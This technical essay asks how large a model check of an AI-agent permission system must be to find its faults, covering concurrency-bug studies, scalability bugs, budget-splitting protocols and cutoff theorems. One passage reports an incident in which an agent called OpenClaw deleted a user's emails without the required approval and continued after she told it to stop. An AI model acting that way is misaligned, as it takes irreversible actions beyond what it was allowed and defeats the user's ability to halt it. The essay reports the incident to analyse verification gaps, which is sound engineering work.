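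Deployed permission systems would show the same effect. A race that needs two agents has far more chances to occur among two thousand, so a fault that a small check could have found becomes more likely to cause harm as the system grows.

The guarantee assumes that all threads agree on one order of events. Gao (2022), in *Probabilistic Testing for Weak Memory Concurrency*, explains that the guarantee fails for programs whose compiler optimizations allow behaviors that no single order could produce. A permission system that keeps copies of its grants on several servers has a related problem, because one server may still accept B's permission after another has deleted it. A model with a single shared record of grants cannot reproduce this behavior at any scope.

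### Bugs that need two threads

In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Lu, Park and colleagues searched the bug databases of four large programs: the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice office suite. They searched for words such as "race" and "deadlock", picked about 500 reports at random from those with a clear explanation and a fix, and kept the 105 that described actual concurrency bugs.

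Of the 105 bugs, 101 needed no more than two threads. For 97 of them, enforcing an order among at most four operations, such as reading a variable or taking a lock, was enough to make the bug appear every time. This closely approximates bug depth, because a few operations can have only a few ordering constraints among them. The check-then-send race is typical of the sample. In 51 of the 74 bugs that were not deadlocks, programmers had expected a group of steps to run without interference but had not enforced it.

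Lu and colleagues explain the low numbers by noting that most threads interact closely with only a few others, even on a server that runs hundreds. A heavy load makes bugs appear more often because it makes the thread orderings that trigger them more likely, not because the bugs need more threads. This explanation also applies to a race between one tool call and one revocation, but it applies less well to a cascading revocation, where a single deletion can affect every agent further down the chain.

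The result has held up in very different software. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 bugs that kernel developers fixed between 2019 and mid-2023. Of these, 28 needed one thread, 169 needed two, and only three needed more.

However, 55 of the 200 bugs also needed an interrupt, a signal from a device that makes the processor stop its current work and run a special routine. Gong and colleagues do not count that routine as a thread, because it runs in place of the thread it interrupts. In one deadlock they studied, thread A holds one lock while thread B holds another and waits for A's. An interrupt then stops A, and its routine tries to take B's lock. Gong and colleagues count two threads for this bug, but a test with those two threads and no interrupts would never show the deadlock.

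A model of a permission system can have the same gap if it includes enough agents but leaves out the timer that expires grants, or the personnel system's message that someone has left the company. A check that left out the corresponding kind of event would miss more than a quarter of the kernel bugs, and adding agents would not help. Which events a model includes can therefore matter more than how many agents it has.

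*Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Musuvathi and Qadeer, 2007) limits the number of preemptions but not the number of steps. Its method checks every execution with no preemptions, then every execution with one, and so on. Musuvathi and Qadeer put seven known bugs, which the programs' developers considered subtle, into three programs, and the method found all of them within three preemptions. It also found nine previously unknown bugs in two larger programs, all within two preemptions.

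One of the previously unknown bugs, again in Dryad, resembles a badly timed revocation. The main thread closes and deletes a communication channel when worker threads may still need it. If the scheduler interrupts a worker at the wrong moment, the worker then tries to use the deleted channel. The failure takes one preemption, but the execution that exposed it also contained six switches that the scheduler did not force. A check that limited all switches to two or three would have missed this execution.

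The nine previously unknown bugs are weaker evidence of shallowness than they seem, because the method could hardly have found deep ones. It examines executions with few preemptions first, and it could not finish the search on these two programs. The Firefox bug is limited evidence for a similar reason, since Burckhardt and colleagues found it with the scheduler set to depth one.

### Machines and inputs

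Threads in one program share memory, whereas agents and the services around them often run on different machines. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They sampled severe failures at random from the developers' issue trackers, leaving out those that the same person had reported and taken on to fix, since these probably came from testing. They reproduced 73 of the failures.

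For each failure, they worked out the smallest number of machines and of input events that would trigger it. An input event is something a tester can cause from outside, such as writing a file, starting a service or cutting off a machine. The cumulative shares were:

| At most | Machines | Input events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |
| 4 | – | 95% |

Of the 48 failures that stopped most or all users from working, 98 percent needed three machines or fewer, the same share as for the rest. Order mattered in 88 percent of the failures that took several inputs. But 74 percent of all the failures were deterministic, meaning that the right inputs in the right order always produced them, regardless of timing inside the software.

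One failure in the Hadoop file system takes three inputs (uploading data, adding to it and starting a second storage machine) but involves several internal steps. A client uploads a block of data, which the coordinating machine labels version 100 and a storage machine saves. Because there is only one copy, the coordinator queues a request to copy version 100. The client then adds to the block, and the storage machine relabels it version 101, but the queued request still refers to version 100. When a second storage machine starts, the coordinator asks the first to copy version 100 to it. The copy fails because the first machine no longer has that version, so the data stays without a backup. An approval that still refers to an earlier draft of a report could go wrong similarly.

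A model of this failure would need about eight steps for the three inputs. At that rate, twelve steps would allow four inputs, enough to cover 95 percent of the sample. This estimate is rough because the number of steps depends on how finely the engineer divides the system's work. In a permission system, some of the twelve steps would also be needed to grant the permissions that the failure requires. A twelve-step limit is therefore more likely than a three-machine limit to hide a fault.

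*An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) covers a narrower class of failures, those that happen when part of a network loses contact with the rest. The researchers studied 136 failures from 25 systems. They took 88 from issue trackers and 16 from the published reports of Jepsen, a testing project, and found the other 32 with their own tool. Most of the failures needed three or fewer events and could be reproduced on three machines. Isolating a single machine was enough to trigger 88 percent of the 136 failures.

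A partial partition also needs at least three machines. Two groups of machines lose contact with each other while a third group can still reach both, so they disagree about which machines are working. Partial partitions accounted for 29 percent of the failures. A permission system could enter the same state if the server that records revocations can reach agent A but not agent B, while A and B can still talk to each other. Alquraan and colleagues saw deleted data reappear in some failures. If that data were a permission grant, its holder would regain access.

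### The bugs that nobody reported

These samples all consist largely of bugs that somebody noticed, reported, understood and fixed. A bug that needs six threads in an unusual order is less likely to pass each of those stages. Lu and colleagues considered only reports with a clear explanation of the cause. Gong and colleagues tested their keyword filter on 100 random changes to the kernel. Five fixed concurrency bugs, and the filter caught three of them. The descriptions of the other two didn't use the usual vocabulary.

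Suppose that one kernel concurrency bug in five really needs more than two threads, so that the true ratio of bugs that need at most two threads to bugs that need more is 4 to 1. The sample has 197 of the first kind and three of the second, a ratio of about 66 to 1. For this selection to explain the difference, a bug that needs at most two threads would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up in the sample as one that needs more. That is a large bias, but the figures can't rule it out, and they don't cover bugs that nobody ever diagnoses.

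Lu and colleagues reply that unreported and unfixed bugs are probably less important than the ones in their sample. That is reasonable for a word processor, where a bug that never bothers anyone does little damage, but less convincing for permissions, because an attacker can search for a rare order of events and repeat the attempt until it works. Permission failures are also harder to notice than most of the failures Yuan and colleagues studied, because an email from an agent that has lost its permission looks like any other email. Only 44 of those 198 failures had an incorrect result as their symptom, and in most of the others a system stopped, hung, slowed down or put data at risk.

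Developers also find bugs by looking for them. Of the 85 kernel bugs whose discovery Gong and colleagues could trace, developers had found 56 by hand, through code review, in-house testing or debugging. Only 7.5 percent of the 200 bugs in the study came with a way to reproduce them. Someone who finds a race by reading code doesn't need the threads to run in the order that triggers it, so rare bugs have a fairer chance of getting into the sample. People reading code presumably have their own bias, though, since it is easier to imagine two threads interfering with each other than five.

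Testing before release also biases the samples in the other direction, because it removes easy faults first. The systems that Yuan and colleagues studied had already been through unit tests, random fault injection and automated bug finders, and users then ran them on large clusters. If failures that need many machines were common, they should have shown up there, yet nearly all the failures needed no more than three machines.

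The evidence least affected by selection comes from Musuvathi and Qadeer, who searched four small programs completely, so they could measure how many preemptions it takes to reach each state, whether or not anyone had reported a bug there. Four preemptions were enough to reach every state of a Bluetooth driver and a simplified file system. Reaching more than 90 percent of the states took six preemptions for a transaction manager and eight for a work queue. Reaching every state of the queue took eleven, although some of its executions contained at least 35.

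These measurements support the idea that a few preemptions expose most of what a program can do. They also show that some states take many more to reach. A fault confined to the last few percent of the queue's states would need nine or more preemptions, at least three times as many as any bug the researchers reported. The four programs ran with at most four threads, so the measurements give no direct evidence about what changes when a system has more.

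### Long histories and large records

A failure that needs few threads and machines can still need a long history. Yuan and colleagues found that 38 percent of the failures occur only in systems that have been running for a long time. For example, HBase splits a table in two once it grows past a certain size, and some failures begin with that split. A table normally takes a great many writes to reach that size, but a tester can force the split on a small table and see the failure at once.

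Engineers can do the same in a model by letting such an event happen at any time. If a permission system discards its oldest revocations when a list is full, engineers can let the modeled system discard one at any step, so that a twelve-step check can reach the consequences. This may produce false alarms, since the real system would discard nothing while the list is short. It also works only for events that engineers think to include.

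Counts of threads and operations also leave out the size of the stored data. Lu and colleagues counted the threads and operations that a bug needs once the program has the right input, and Burckhardt and colleagues likewise assume that the tester supplies that input. A bug that appears only when a table has a million rows could still count as a two-thread bug. In a permission system, the stored data includes the delegation chains. The revocation routine that stops after a hundred links fails on one machine, with one thread and no special timing, so by these measures it is among the simplest faults possible. It is large only by a count of inputs, because building the chain takes about a hundred grants, which would put it among the 5 percent of failures that need more than four inputs.

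## Permission failures that appear only at large sizes

The revocation routine that stops after a hundred links has a size-dependent fault, meaning that its smallest counterexample grows with a constant in the design. If the programmer changes the hundred to a thousand, the shortest chain that exposes the fault becomes about ten times as long. If the constant is large enough, no computer can search a scope that includes the smallest counterexample.

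### Revocation that stops after five levels

Suppose revocation in the running example deletes the grant that the person names and its descendants, but only down to five levels below it, so deeper grants survive. A programmer might add such a limit so that a long cascade cannot tie up the server. Suppose the system also refuses any grant that would close a loop. Without that rule, six agents would be enough to expose the fault.

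The person grants "send" to A1, A1 grants it to A2, and so on down to A7. Then the person revokes the grant to A1. The system deletes the grants one to five levels below the revoked one, which run from A1's grant to A2 through A5's grant to A6. The grant from A6 to A7 is six levels below, so it stays in the record. A7 can still send email, although no chain of grants connects it to the person.

This counterexample takes seven agents and eight steps. A check with six agents passes however many steps it covers, because without loops no grant can be more than five levels below another. At that size, the limited routine deletes exactly the same grants as a routine with no limit, so both designs satisfy the same properties. A clean result with six agents is therefore no evidence that the fault is absent.

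With a limit of *L* levels, the smallest counterexample has *L* + 2 agents and *L* + 3 steps. A SAT solver can probably handle seven agents, since the record has 49 possible entries and the trace's nine states need at least 441 variables. With a limit of 100 levels, the trace needs 102 agents, 103 steps and more than a million variables.

### Making the constant smaller

Engineers can lower the limit on how many levels a revocation spreads down a chain of grants, instead of enlarging the scope of the check. With a limit of one level, a check with three agents and four steps finds the failure. The person grants "send" to A, A grants it to B, B grants it to C, and the person revokes the grant to A. The system deletes the grants to A and B, but C keeps its access.

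A violation at one level is evidence about the real design only if it can be extended to the real constant. This one can, because each extra level adds one agent to the chain. The engineer can confirm this with an eight-step test that runs the seven-agent chain on the actual software.

A clean result from the smaller model is harder to transfer, because every violation at the real value would need a counterpart at the small one. This is premise 2 with a constant in place of the number of agents. It is plausible if the design only compares counts with the constant and the small value still allows every kind of behavior. A queue with room for one message can never deliver two in the wrong order, so a model with that queue would miss any fault that depends on reordering. Trying two or three small values is an easy precaution.

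Constants that interact have to shrink together, in a way that preserves the right relation between them. Suppose the system also caps a delegation chain at *D* agents. If *D* is at most *L* + 1, revocation reaches the end of every chain, so the revocation limit is harmless. A design with a limit of ten levels and a cap of twelve agents has a fault. Halving both numbers gives a model with five levels and six agents, which no longer has the fault. Subtracting nine from both gives a model with one level and three agents, which still has it. The fault in this design depends on the difference between the two numbers, but in a design that splits a budget it may depend on their ratio.

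None of this helps if the model omits the constant. If the software stops deleting at five levels but an engineer models the rule as "delete every grant below this one", the checker will find no error from that limit at any scope.

### Lists, counters and totals

Many ordinary limits can produce size-dependent faults. The designs and numbers in this table are invented:

| Design | Violation | Smallest size | With smaller constants |
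|---|---|---|---|
| A list keeps the latest 1,000 revocations | The next revocation pushes out the oldest, and a revoked token works again | 1,001 revocations | Room for one, two revocations |
| A cache holds restrictions for 500 sessions, and a session with no entry is unrestricted | A new session displaces an old session's restrictions | 501 sessions | Room for one, two sessions |
| Agents have 16-bit numbers that wrap around | A new agent gets an old agent's number and permissions | 65,537 agents | Two numbers, three agents |
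| A server accepts 100 revocations a minute and drops the rest | An agent keeps its access | 101 revocations in a minute | One a minute, two revocations |
| A person's budget is $500, and each sub-agent may spend $100 | The sub-agents together overspend | Six sub-agents | Budget of $1, two sub-agents with $1 each |
| A request may return ten records, and nobody may extract more than 1,000 | Permitted requests add up to a forbidden total | 101 requests | One record each, limit of one, two requests |

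Only two of these six faults depend on the number of agents, so a check with many agents but few revocations, sessions or requests would miss the other four.

*Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues, 2026) describes a size limit in Storm, a system for processing streams of data. Storm identified its worker threads by 16-bit numbers, which limited a deployment to about 32,000 workers. This only stopped the system from growing, but it would have been a security failure if Storm had reused the numbers and attached permissions to them.

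An incident with an AI agent called OpenClaw resembles the case of the full cache. Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, quotes an account by Summer Yue, who had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses an agent's earlier conversation to make room for more. According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction during compaction, began deleting emails, and continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop.

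That explanation may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had also deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive and may have missed some. Even so, checking a model that treated the approval rule as permanent would not have found this failure at any scope. Checking would find it with only one email if the model let compaction remove any instruction at any step.

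In the table's last two rows, each action is permitted and only the total is forbidden. A property that covers only whether each request was allowed would hold at every size, so the property has to include the total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a permission system that tracks such totals. Each session has six ceilings, including one on irreversible effects and one on the cumulative "blast radius", roughly how much the agents' actions can affect. Infrastructure outside the agents records what they have done and checks that record before each new action. An engineer could check this design with ceilings of one or two.

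### Budgets split among sub-agents

Attenuation does not protect a budget. A parent agent with $100 left can give two sub-agents permission to spend $100 each. Neither permission is broader than the parent's, but together they allow $200 of spending. To prevent this, the parent has to divide the money instead of copying the permission.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a simple rule keeps a tree of agents of any size within budget. Under this rule, an agent's own costs plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents may not exceed its own budget. An agent without sub-agents has only its own costs, which its budget covers. If every sub-agent and everything below it stays within budget, the rule keeps their parent within budget too. The same argument applies at each level up to the root. Retries draw on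 the same pool, which only decreases.

Refunds make the problem harder. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a coordinator that may make two payments and allocates one each to workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator gives up on A and takes back A's unit of budget.
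4. B spends that unit on another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have made three payments with authority for two, although the allocations never added up to more than two. Waiting longer before the refund would not remove the fault, because the coordinator cannot tell a payment that never happened from one whose reply is late. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a unit stays charged after a timeout until the system receives an authenticated receipt, or proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can. If neither arrives, the unit may stay frozen permanently.

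A TLA+ model of the protocol has two units of budget and two actors. Messages can time out, and processes can crash and restart. TLC checked all 16,592 reachable states and found no violation, so the result covers runs of any length within the model's limits. A second model, of budgets that split and merge again, had only 21 states and no violation.

The researchers then weakened each model to test whether TLC would detect the flaws. When a timeout triggered a refund, TLC found a violation at depth four. When a merge accepted outdated certificates without checking them for overlap, four units of budget became eight. They also ran a prototype through ten schedules of crashes, lost replies and late payments, killing a process nine times, and found no overspending.

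A budget of two units should be enough to expose double spending. If each payment uses one unit, 501 payments on a budget of 500 mean that at least one unit was spent twice, just as three payments on a budget of two do. This reasoning doesn't extend to the number of actors, because a fault that arises only after a unit has passed through five workers can't appear in a check with fewer than five.

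For larger systems, Zhu and Wang rely on a handwritten proof, which assumes, among other things, that agents can pay only through a gateway that enforces the protocol. They also note that their first model gives each unit exactly one location. TLC therefore could never have found a unit in two places at once, so they treat the absence of such a case as a sanity check.

### Scalability bugs in large deployments

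Distributed systems provide evidence about how often real faults depend on size. In *Scalability Bugs*, Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues (2017) collected 38 bugs from seven systems whose symptoms typically appear in large deployments but not in small ones. They reproduced three bugs from the Cassandra database in tests with 32, 64, 128 and 256 nodes (running copies of the software). Two of the three showed no symptoms at 128 nodes.

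Cassandra nodes regularly send each other gossip messages, which also show that the sender is running. In one bug, when a large cluster starts up, the work of processing each message grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so ten times as many nodes means about a thousand times as much work. Messages pile up, nodes pass on outdated information, and nodes mark live peers as dead. The developers had chosen gossip partly because its design was known to scale, but the analysis of that design left out message processing time.

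*ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) expanded the collection to 55 bugs, all from deployments of 100 to 1,900 nodes. Loops over data that grows with the system caused 52 of them, and 40 of those were in operations such as starting a cluster or removing a node, which run far less often than ordinary reads and writes. Test clusters were too small to trigger the bugs, and the tests often left out the operation needed to trigger them as well. Extrapolating from small clusters also fails when they don't yet show the symptom.

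Later collections are larger. Stuardo Moraga (2022), in *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems*, selected 350 size-dependent faults from about 110,000 issue reports and found that 61 percent were discovered only after deployment. Zhu and colleagues found 444 such faults in more than 199,000 reports from ten systems, or about one in 450. The true share among bugs is probably higher, because many reports do not describe bugs and the researchers had no reliable keywords to search for. Still, the figure is consistent with the finding by Yuan and colleagues that three machines are enough to produce nearly all severe failures in similar systems. Size-dependent faults seem to be a small minority of bugs, but checks limited to small sizes systematically miss them.

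Of the 444 faults, 176 appeared only with a large amount of stored data, 154 with a large load, 98 with many nodes and 16 with many simultaneous failures. Adding nodes alone would therefore have targeted only 22 percent of them.

Most of these faults concern time or memory. Zhu and colleagues classify 113 as logic errors, and 64 of those are leaks of memory or other resources. The other 49, which make up 11 percent of the collection, are races and corner cases such as Storm's worker numbers. These 49 are the most similar to the faults in the table above.

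Tools can now find some scalability bugs without a large cluster. Stuardo and colleagues ran up to 512 nodes on one ordinary computer by replacing each slow calculation with a pause of its recorded length and then supplying its stored result. They also found that 30 nodes were enough to identify which data structures grow with a cluster, although no symptoms were visible at that size. Zhu and colleagues built a tool that looks for loops that grow in this way, and it fully detected 36 of 55 known faults involving time or memory. It does not look for logic errors, so it would probably miss a revocation routine that stops after five levels.

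### When overload lets an action through

A slow permission system can still satisfy the property being checked. If the property is that no revoked agent gets access, it can hold even when every request takes an hour. In Stuardo Moraga's collection, poor performance was the most common symptom, mentioned in 57 percent of the reports. None of the six symptom categories is unauthorized access, so the collection does not show how often overload leads to it.

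Overload can cause a violation if the gateway allows an action when its permission check takes too long. Suppose a permission service can read a million grants a second. Each of *n* agents makes one request a second, and each check reads *n* grants, so the service must read *n*² grants a second. With 500 agents it uses a quarter of its capacity, and with 1,000 it can just keep up. With 1,100 it needs 1.21 million reads a second, and after ten seconds a new request waits more than two seconds. If the gateway allows any action whose check takes longer than two seconds, agents with revoked permissions can act. If it refuses those actions instead, the property still holds, but the gateway also blocks legitimate actions.

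Overload can also make a system lose a revocation. Stuardo Moraga describes a case in the Hadoop file system where reports from 256 storage nodes filled the coordinator's queue of 1,000 requests, and the coordinator then dropped requests from users. A permission system that put revocations in such a queue could drop one and leave an agent with access it should have lost. A coordinator that wrongly declares a busy agent dead and reassigns its budget can also cause the double payment that Zhu and Wang describe.

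Models for Alloy and TLC usually have no clock and no limit on how fast a service works, so adding agents to the model never overloads anything. Engineers can let any permission check time out at any step, much as Zhu and Wang's model does for payments. The gateway's fault then appears with one agent, A, and three steps: the person grants "send" to A, the person revokes it, and A sends an email when the check times out. Engineers still need a load test to find how many agents would overload the real service.

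## Cutoff theorems: when a small check settles every size

The revocation routine that stops after five levels passes every check with six agents and fails with seven. If an engineer knew that no fault in such a design could need more than seven agents, one check at that size would be enough. Cutoff theorems provide such limits for whole classes of designs. Where one applies, it proves premise 2, which otherwise depends on what past faults were like.

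A parameterized system is a family of systems, one for each number of components, that all follow the same rules. A number *c* is a cutoff for the family and a property if every system of size *c* or larger satisfies the property exactly when the system of size *c* does. A check at size *c* then settles all larger sizes. In the running example, it also settles the smaller sizes, because extra agents can stay idle.

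### Cutoffs that exist but are no use

For a single design and a single property, a cutoff nearly always exists. When spare agents can stand idle, the smallest size with a violation is a cutoff, and if no size has a violation, any number is a cutoff. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) notes that a cutoff exists for any system and any safety property, meaning a property that forbids reaching a bad state. The cutoff for the five-level routine is seven, and any number is a cutoff for the path rule. But an engineer can't use these numbers to plan a check, because finding them this way requires already knowing whether the design is correct. The engineer needs a number that comes from visible features of the design, such as how many states an agent can be in.

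Sometimes a cutoff exists but no algorithm can calculate it. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) studies networks whose processes pass a single token to one another. It proves that every family of network shapes has a cutoff once one fixes how many processes the property names and how deeply it nests statements about possible futures. It also constructs a family for which no algorithm can calculate the cutoff from the number of processes named. If one could, checking every network up to the cutoff would solve a problem that the paper proves unsolvable.

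A cutoff can also be computable but far too large to check. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) surveys systems of identical, unnamed processes. When every process hears every message, an algorithm can decide whether some number of processes can reach an unsafe state, but its running time must grow faster than any primitive recursive function. These functions include 2^*n*, 2^(2^*n*) and every taller tower of exponents of fixed height. Jaber and colleagues conclude that the cutoffs for these systems grow just as fast.

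### Why no method works for every design

*Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) proves that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take an arbitrary infinite family of finite systems and always determine correctly whether every member satisfies a property. A computer can check any one member, given enough time, but it can't finish checking infinitely many.

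Esparza sketches a short proof that uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of cells. Each agent represents one cell and stores its symbol, whether the machine's read-write head is there, and, if so, the machine's internal state. Agents pass the head to their left or right neighbor by sending messages. If the machine accepts its input, it does so after using some finite number *N* of cells, so the system with *N* agents reaches a state in which one agent records acceptance. If the machine never accepts, no system of any size reaches such a state. A method that settled every size would therefore decide whether an arbitrary machine accepts its input, and Turing's work shows that no method can.

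The proof needs agents that can address a particular neighbor, so it does not apply to Esparza's nameless processes. It is harder to rule out for permission systems, because a grant names its giver and its receiver, and a chain of grants therefore gives each agent a neighbor on either side. Whether a particular set of access-control rules is simple enough to have a usable bound depends on what the rules let agents do with those names.

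Oetsch and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given scope is sufficient, even for Horn programs, which draw conclusions only from facts that are present and never from the absence of a fact. The two-line delegation policy for "holds" is a Horn program. The result remains true even if another Horn program supplies the correct answers.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could decide whether passing every test of scope *n* implies that a program is correct. Take two Horn programs, P and Q, with Q as the standard of correctness. There are finitely many inputs of scope *n* up to renaming, so an engineer can run both programs on all of them. If any outputs differ, the programs are not equivalent. If all the outputs match, the engineer can run the algorithm to determine whether P and Q also agree on every larger input. The engineer could therefore always find out whether two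 Horn programs are equivalent, which Shmueli proved impossible in 1987.

These results rule out a universal method for choosing the scope, but several narrower classes of designs have cutoffs.

### Keeping the named agents and a few helpers

One such class consists of identical agents whose steps depend at most on some other agent being in a given local state, meaning the state of that one agent. Consider an invented design in which each agent is idle, drafting, reviewing or sending, and all start idle:

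- An idle agent may start drafting at any time.
- An idle agent may start reviewing if some other agent is drafting.
- A drafting agent may start sending if some other agent is reviewing.
- A reviewing agent may become idle at any time.

The property is that no two agents are ever sending at once. Suppose a run with 1,000 agents violates it, because agents A and B end up sending together. The run may contain thousands of steps and many different reviewers. A much smaller system can produce the same violation:

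1. Keep A and B, and let them take the same steps in the same order as before.
2. Add a helper that copies the first agent ever to start drafting, up to that moment, and then stays in the drafting state.
3. Add a second helper that copies the first agent ever to start reviewing, up to that moment, and then stays in the reviewing state.

Whenever A or B needed a reviewer in the original run, some agent had already started reviewing, so in the smaller run the second helper is already reviewing. The second helper could start only if another agent was drafting, and the first helper already was. Every step in the smaller run is therefore possible, and A and B still end up sending together. The smaller run has four agents, which are A and B from the property and one helper for each state that appears in the rules.

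Checking four agents therefore settles this property for every larger number. Three are enough to show the violation, since A and B can both draft while C reviews, and then both can send. A check with only two agents would miss it, because when the second agent tries to start sending, the only other agent is already sending and can't be reviewing.

Emerson and Kahlon proved the general theorem in 2000. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, a survey by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues (2016), gives the cutoff as *q* + 2 when each agent has *q* local states and every condition is of this "some other agent" type. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, by Jacobs and Sakr (2017), improves on this by counting the different conditions instead of the states, since one helper can serve every step that has the same condition. With *g* different conditions and a property that names *k* agents, the cutoff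 is *g* + *k* + 1. For the example, this gives five, one more than the replay needs, but the theorem also covers properties of runs that never end.

In the argument, a helper can repeat what another agent did, so every agent must follow the same rules from the same starting state. A formal model in which any agent can take any permitted step meets this requirement, but a deployment that mixes different AI models may not.

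### Rules that require an absence

The replay fails if a step also requires that no other agent is in some state. Suppose an agent that is sending may delete the draft only if no other agent is reviewing. In the original run, the reviewer returned to idle and A then deleted the draft. In the smaller run, the second helper is still reviewing, so A can never delete the draft.

Letting the helper return to idle does not fix the argument, because another agent may need a reviewer later. The helper would have to be present at some moments and absent at others, and one agent may be unable to reproduce a pattern that hundreds of reviewers created together. Bloem and colleagues report that the problem is undecidable when rules can combine both types of condition.

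If the only conditions on other agents are conditions of absence, removing an agent can never make a condition false. An engineer can therefore delete every agent that the property does not name and replay the rest of the run. This does not work for deadlocks, because removing the agents that block others frees the blocked ones. The smaller system must therefore keep enough agents to preserve the deadlock.

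The table gives the published cutoffs. Its last column assumes agents with 40 local states, two different conditions and a property that names one agent.

| Conditions in the rules | What the cutoff covers | Cutoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence only | Properties over time, counting states | *q* + 2 | 42 |
| Presence only | Properties of *k* agents, counting conditions | *g* + *k* + 1 | 4 |
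| Absence only | Properties of *k* agents, if deadlocks cannot occur | *k* + 1 | 2 |
| Absence only | Deadlocks as well | 2*q* + 1 | 81 |
| Both | No general cutoff | – | – |

The cutoffs for absence assume that an agent in its starting state never blocks another agent, and the one for deadlocks also assumes that an agent can stay in that state indefinitely. A system that counts idle accounts against a limit would break the first assumption.

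*Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness* (Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov, 2015) extended these results to promises such as "every request eventually gets an answer", assuming that no agent waits forever for its turn. Its cutoffs grow in proportion to the number of local states, and it proved that no smaller cutoff works for all agents with that many states. Jacobs and Sakr's smaller cutoffs are consistent with this because they use more information about each design. The practical lesson for engineers is to keep the conditions few and simple, and to worry less about an agent's private detail, which adds little to the check if other agents never react to it.

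### Passing a token around a ring

Some systems control access with a token. The processes form a ring, and only the one holding the token may use a shared resource. Emerson and Namjoshi proved that checking a ring of two to five processes, depending on the property, settles whether the property holds in every larger ring, however complicated each process is. *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) gives the example of checking that two processes never have access at the same time and that each request eventually succeeds, for which four processes are enough.

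Aminof and colleagues extended the result to properties that cover every choice of *k* processes. For a ring, the cutoff is 2*k* processes. The *k* chosen processes divide the rest of the ring into at most *k* stretches, and the property depends only on the token entering each stretch at one end and later leaving at the other, so a single process can replace each stretch. If every process can pass the token directly to every other, one process can replace all the unchosen ones, and the cutoff is *k* + 1.

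The cutoff depends on the form of the property as well as on the system. An earlier paper had stated that 2*k* also works when the property mixes "every process" with "some process". Aminof and colleagues refute this with the statement that there are two processes such that every process is one of them or next to one of them. This statement refers to three processes, so the published cutoff was six. But two processes have at most four neighbors between them, so the statement is true in a ring of six and false in a ring of seven. An engineer who relied on the published cutoff would have correctly verified the statement for a ring of six, then wrongly concluded that it held for larger rings. Jacobs and Khalimov helped write both the original claim and the correction.

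Small changes to how the token works remove the cutoff. If the token carries a single bit that processes can change, the problem is undecidable even in a one-way ring. It is also undecidable in a two-way ring if processes can choose which direction to send the token and which to receive it from. In the proof by Aminof and colleagues, one process acts as a controller, and each of the others stores one bit for each of two counters. The controller sends the token one way around the ring to select a command, such as "add one", and the other way to carry it out. A ring of *n* processes can count to *n* − 1, so larger rings can run longer computations. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so the first violation can occur at a size that no formula predicts.

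Delegated authority resembles the versions without a cutoff. An agent chooses who receives a permission, and the permission has content. Unlike a token, it also stays with the giver. The small cutoffs for token rings therefore cannot justify checking delegation only at a small scope, though they could be useful for a part of a permission system that rotates a single right, such as a lock on the grant record.

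### A simple design that needs sixteen processes

Jaber and colleagues give a short example of a simple design that needs a large check. It consists mainly of two loops, one with three positions and one with five. The first action puts one process on the first position of the short loop and all the others on the first position of the long one. Each later action removes the process that triggers it from the long loop for good and moves every other process forward one position. An error becomes possible only when the process in the short loop is at its last position and the processes still in the long loop are at theirs.

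The short loop is at its last position after 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14 moves, and the long loop after 4, 9 or 14, so both are first there together after 14 moves. Starting the loops and causing the error take one more action each, for a total of 16. Each process can trigger only one action, so the error needs 16 processes, and a check with 15 processes finds no error.

If the two loops have *a* and *b* positions, and *a* and *b* have no common factor, the error needs *a*·*b* + 1 processes, which is 10,404 for loops of 101 and 103 positions. A permission system could behave this way if each agent had a single-use credential and every use advanced two rotating schedules, perhaps one for reviewers and one for keys. Unlike the hundred-link revocation limit, the number 10,404 would not appear in the design for an engineer to notice.

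Jaber and colleagues also identified conditions that exclude such cases. Roughly, a process must be able to reach the state named in the property without needing a partner in some other particular state. The cutoff is then the number of processes that must be in that state to violate the property. For example, if at most two smoke detectors in a network may report a fire, three reports break the rule, so the cutoff is three. A program can test the conditions quickly by examining the definition of a single process.

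Seven applications met the conditions, including a lock service, a data store and a landing protocol for small aircraft. Their cutoffs ranged from two to five, and every check at the cutoff took less than 20 seconds. Without a cutoff, larger checks would have helped little, because for every application they exceeded a 30-minute limit once there were more than nine processes.

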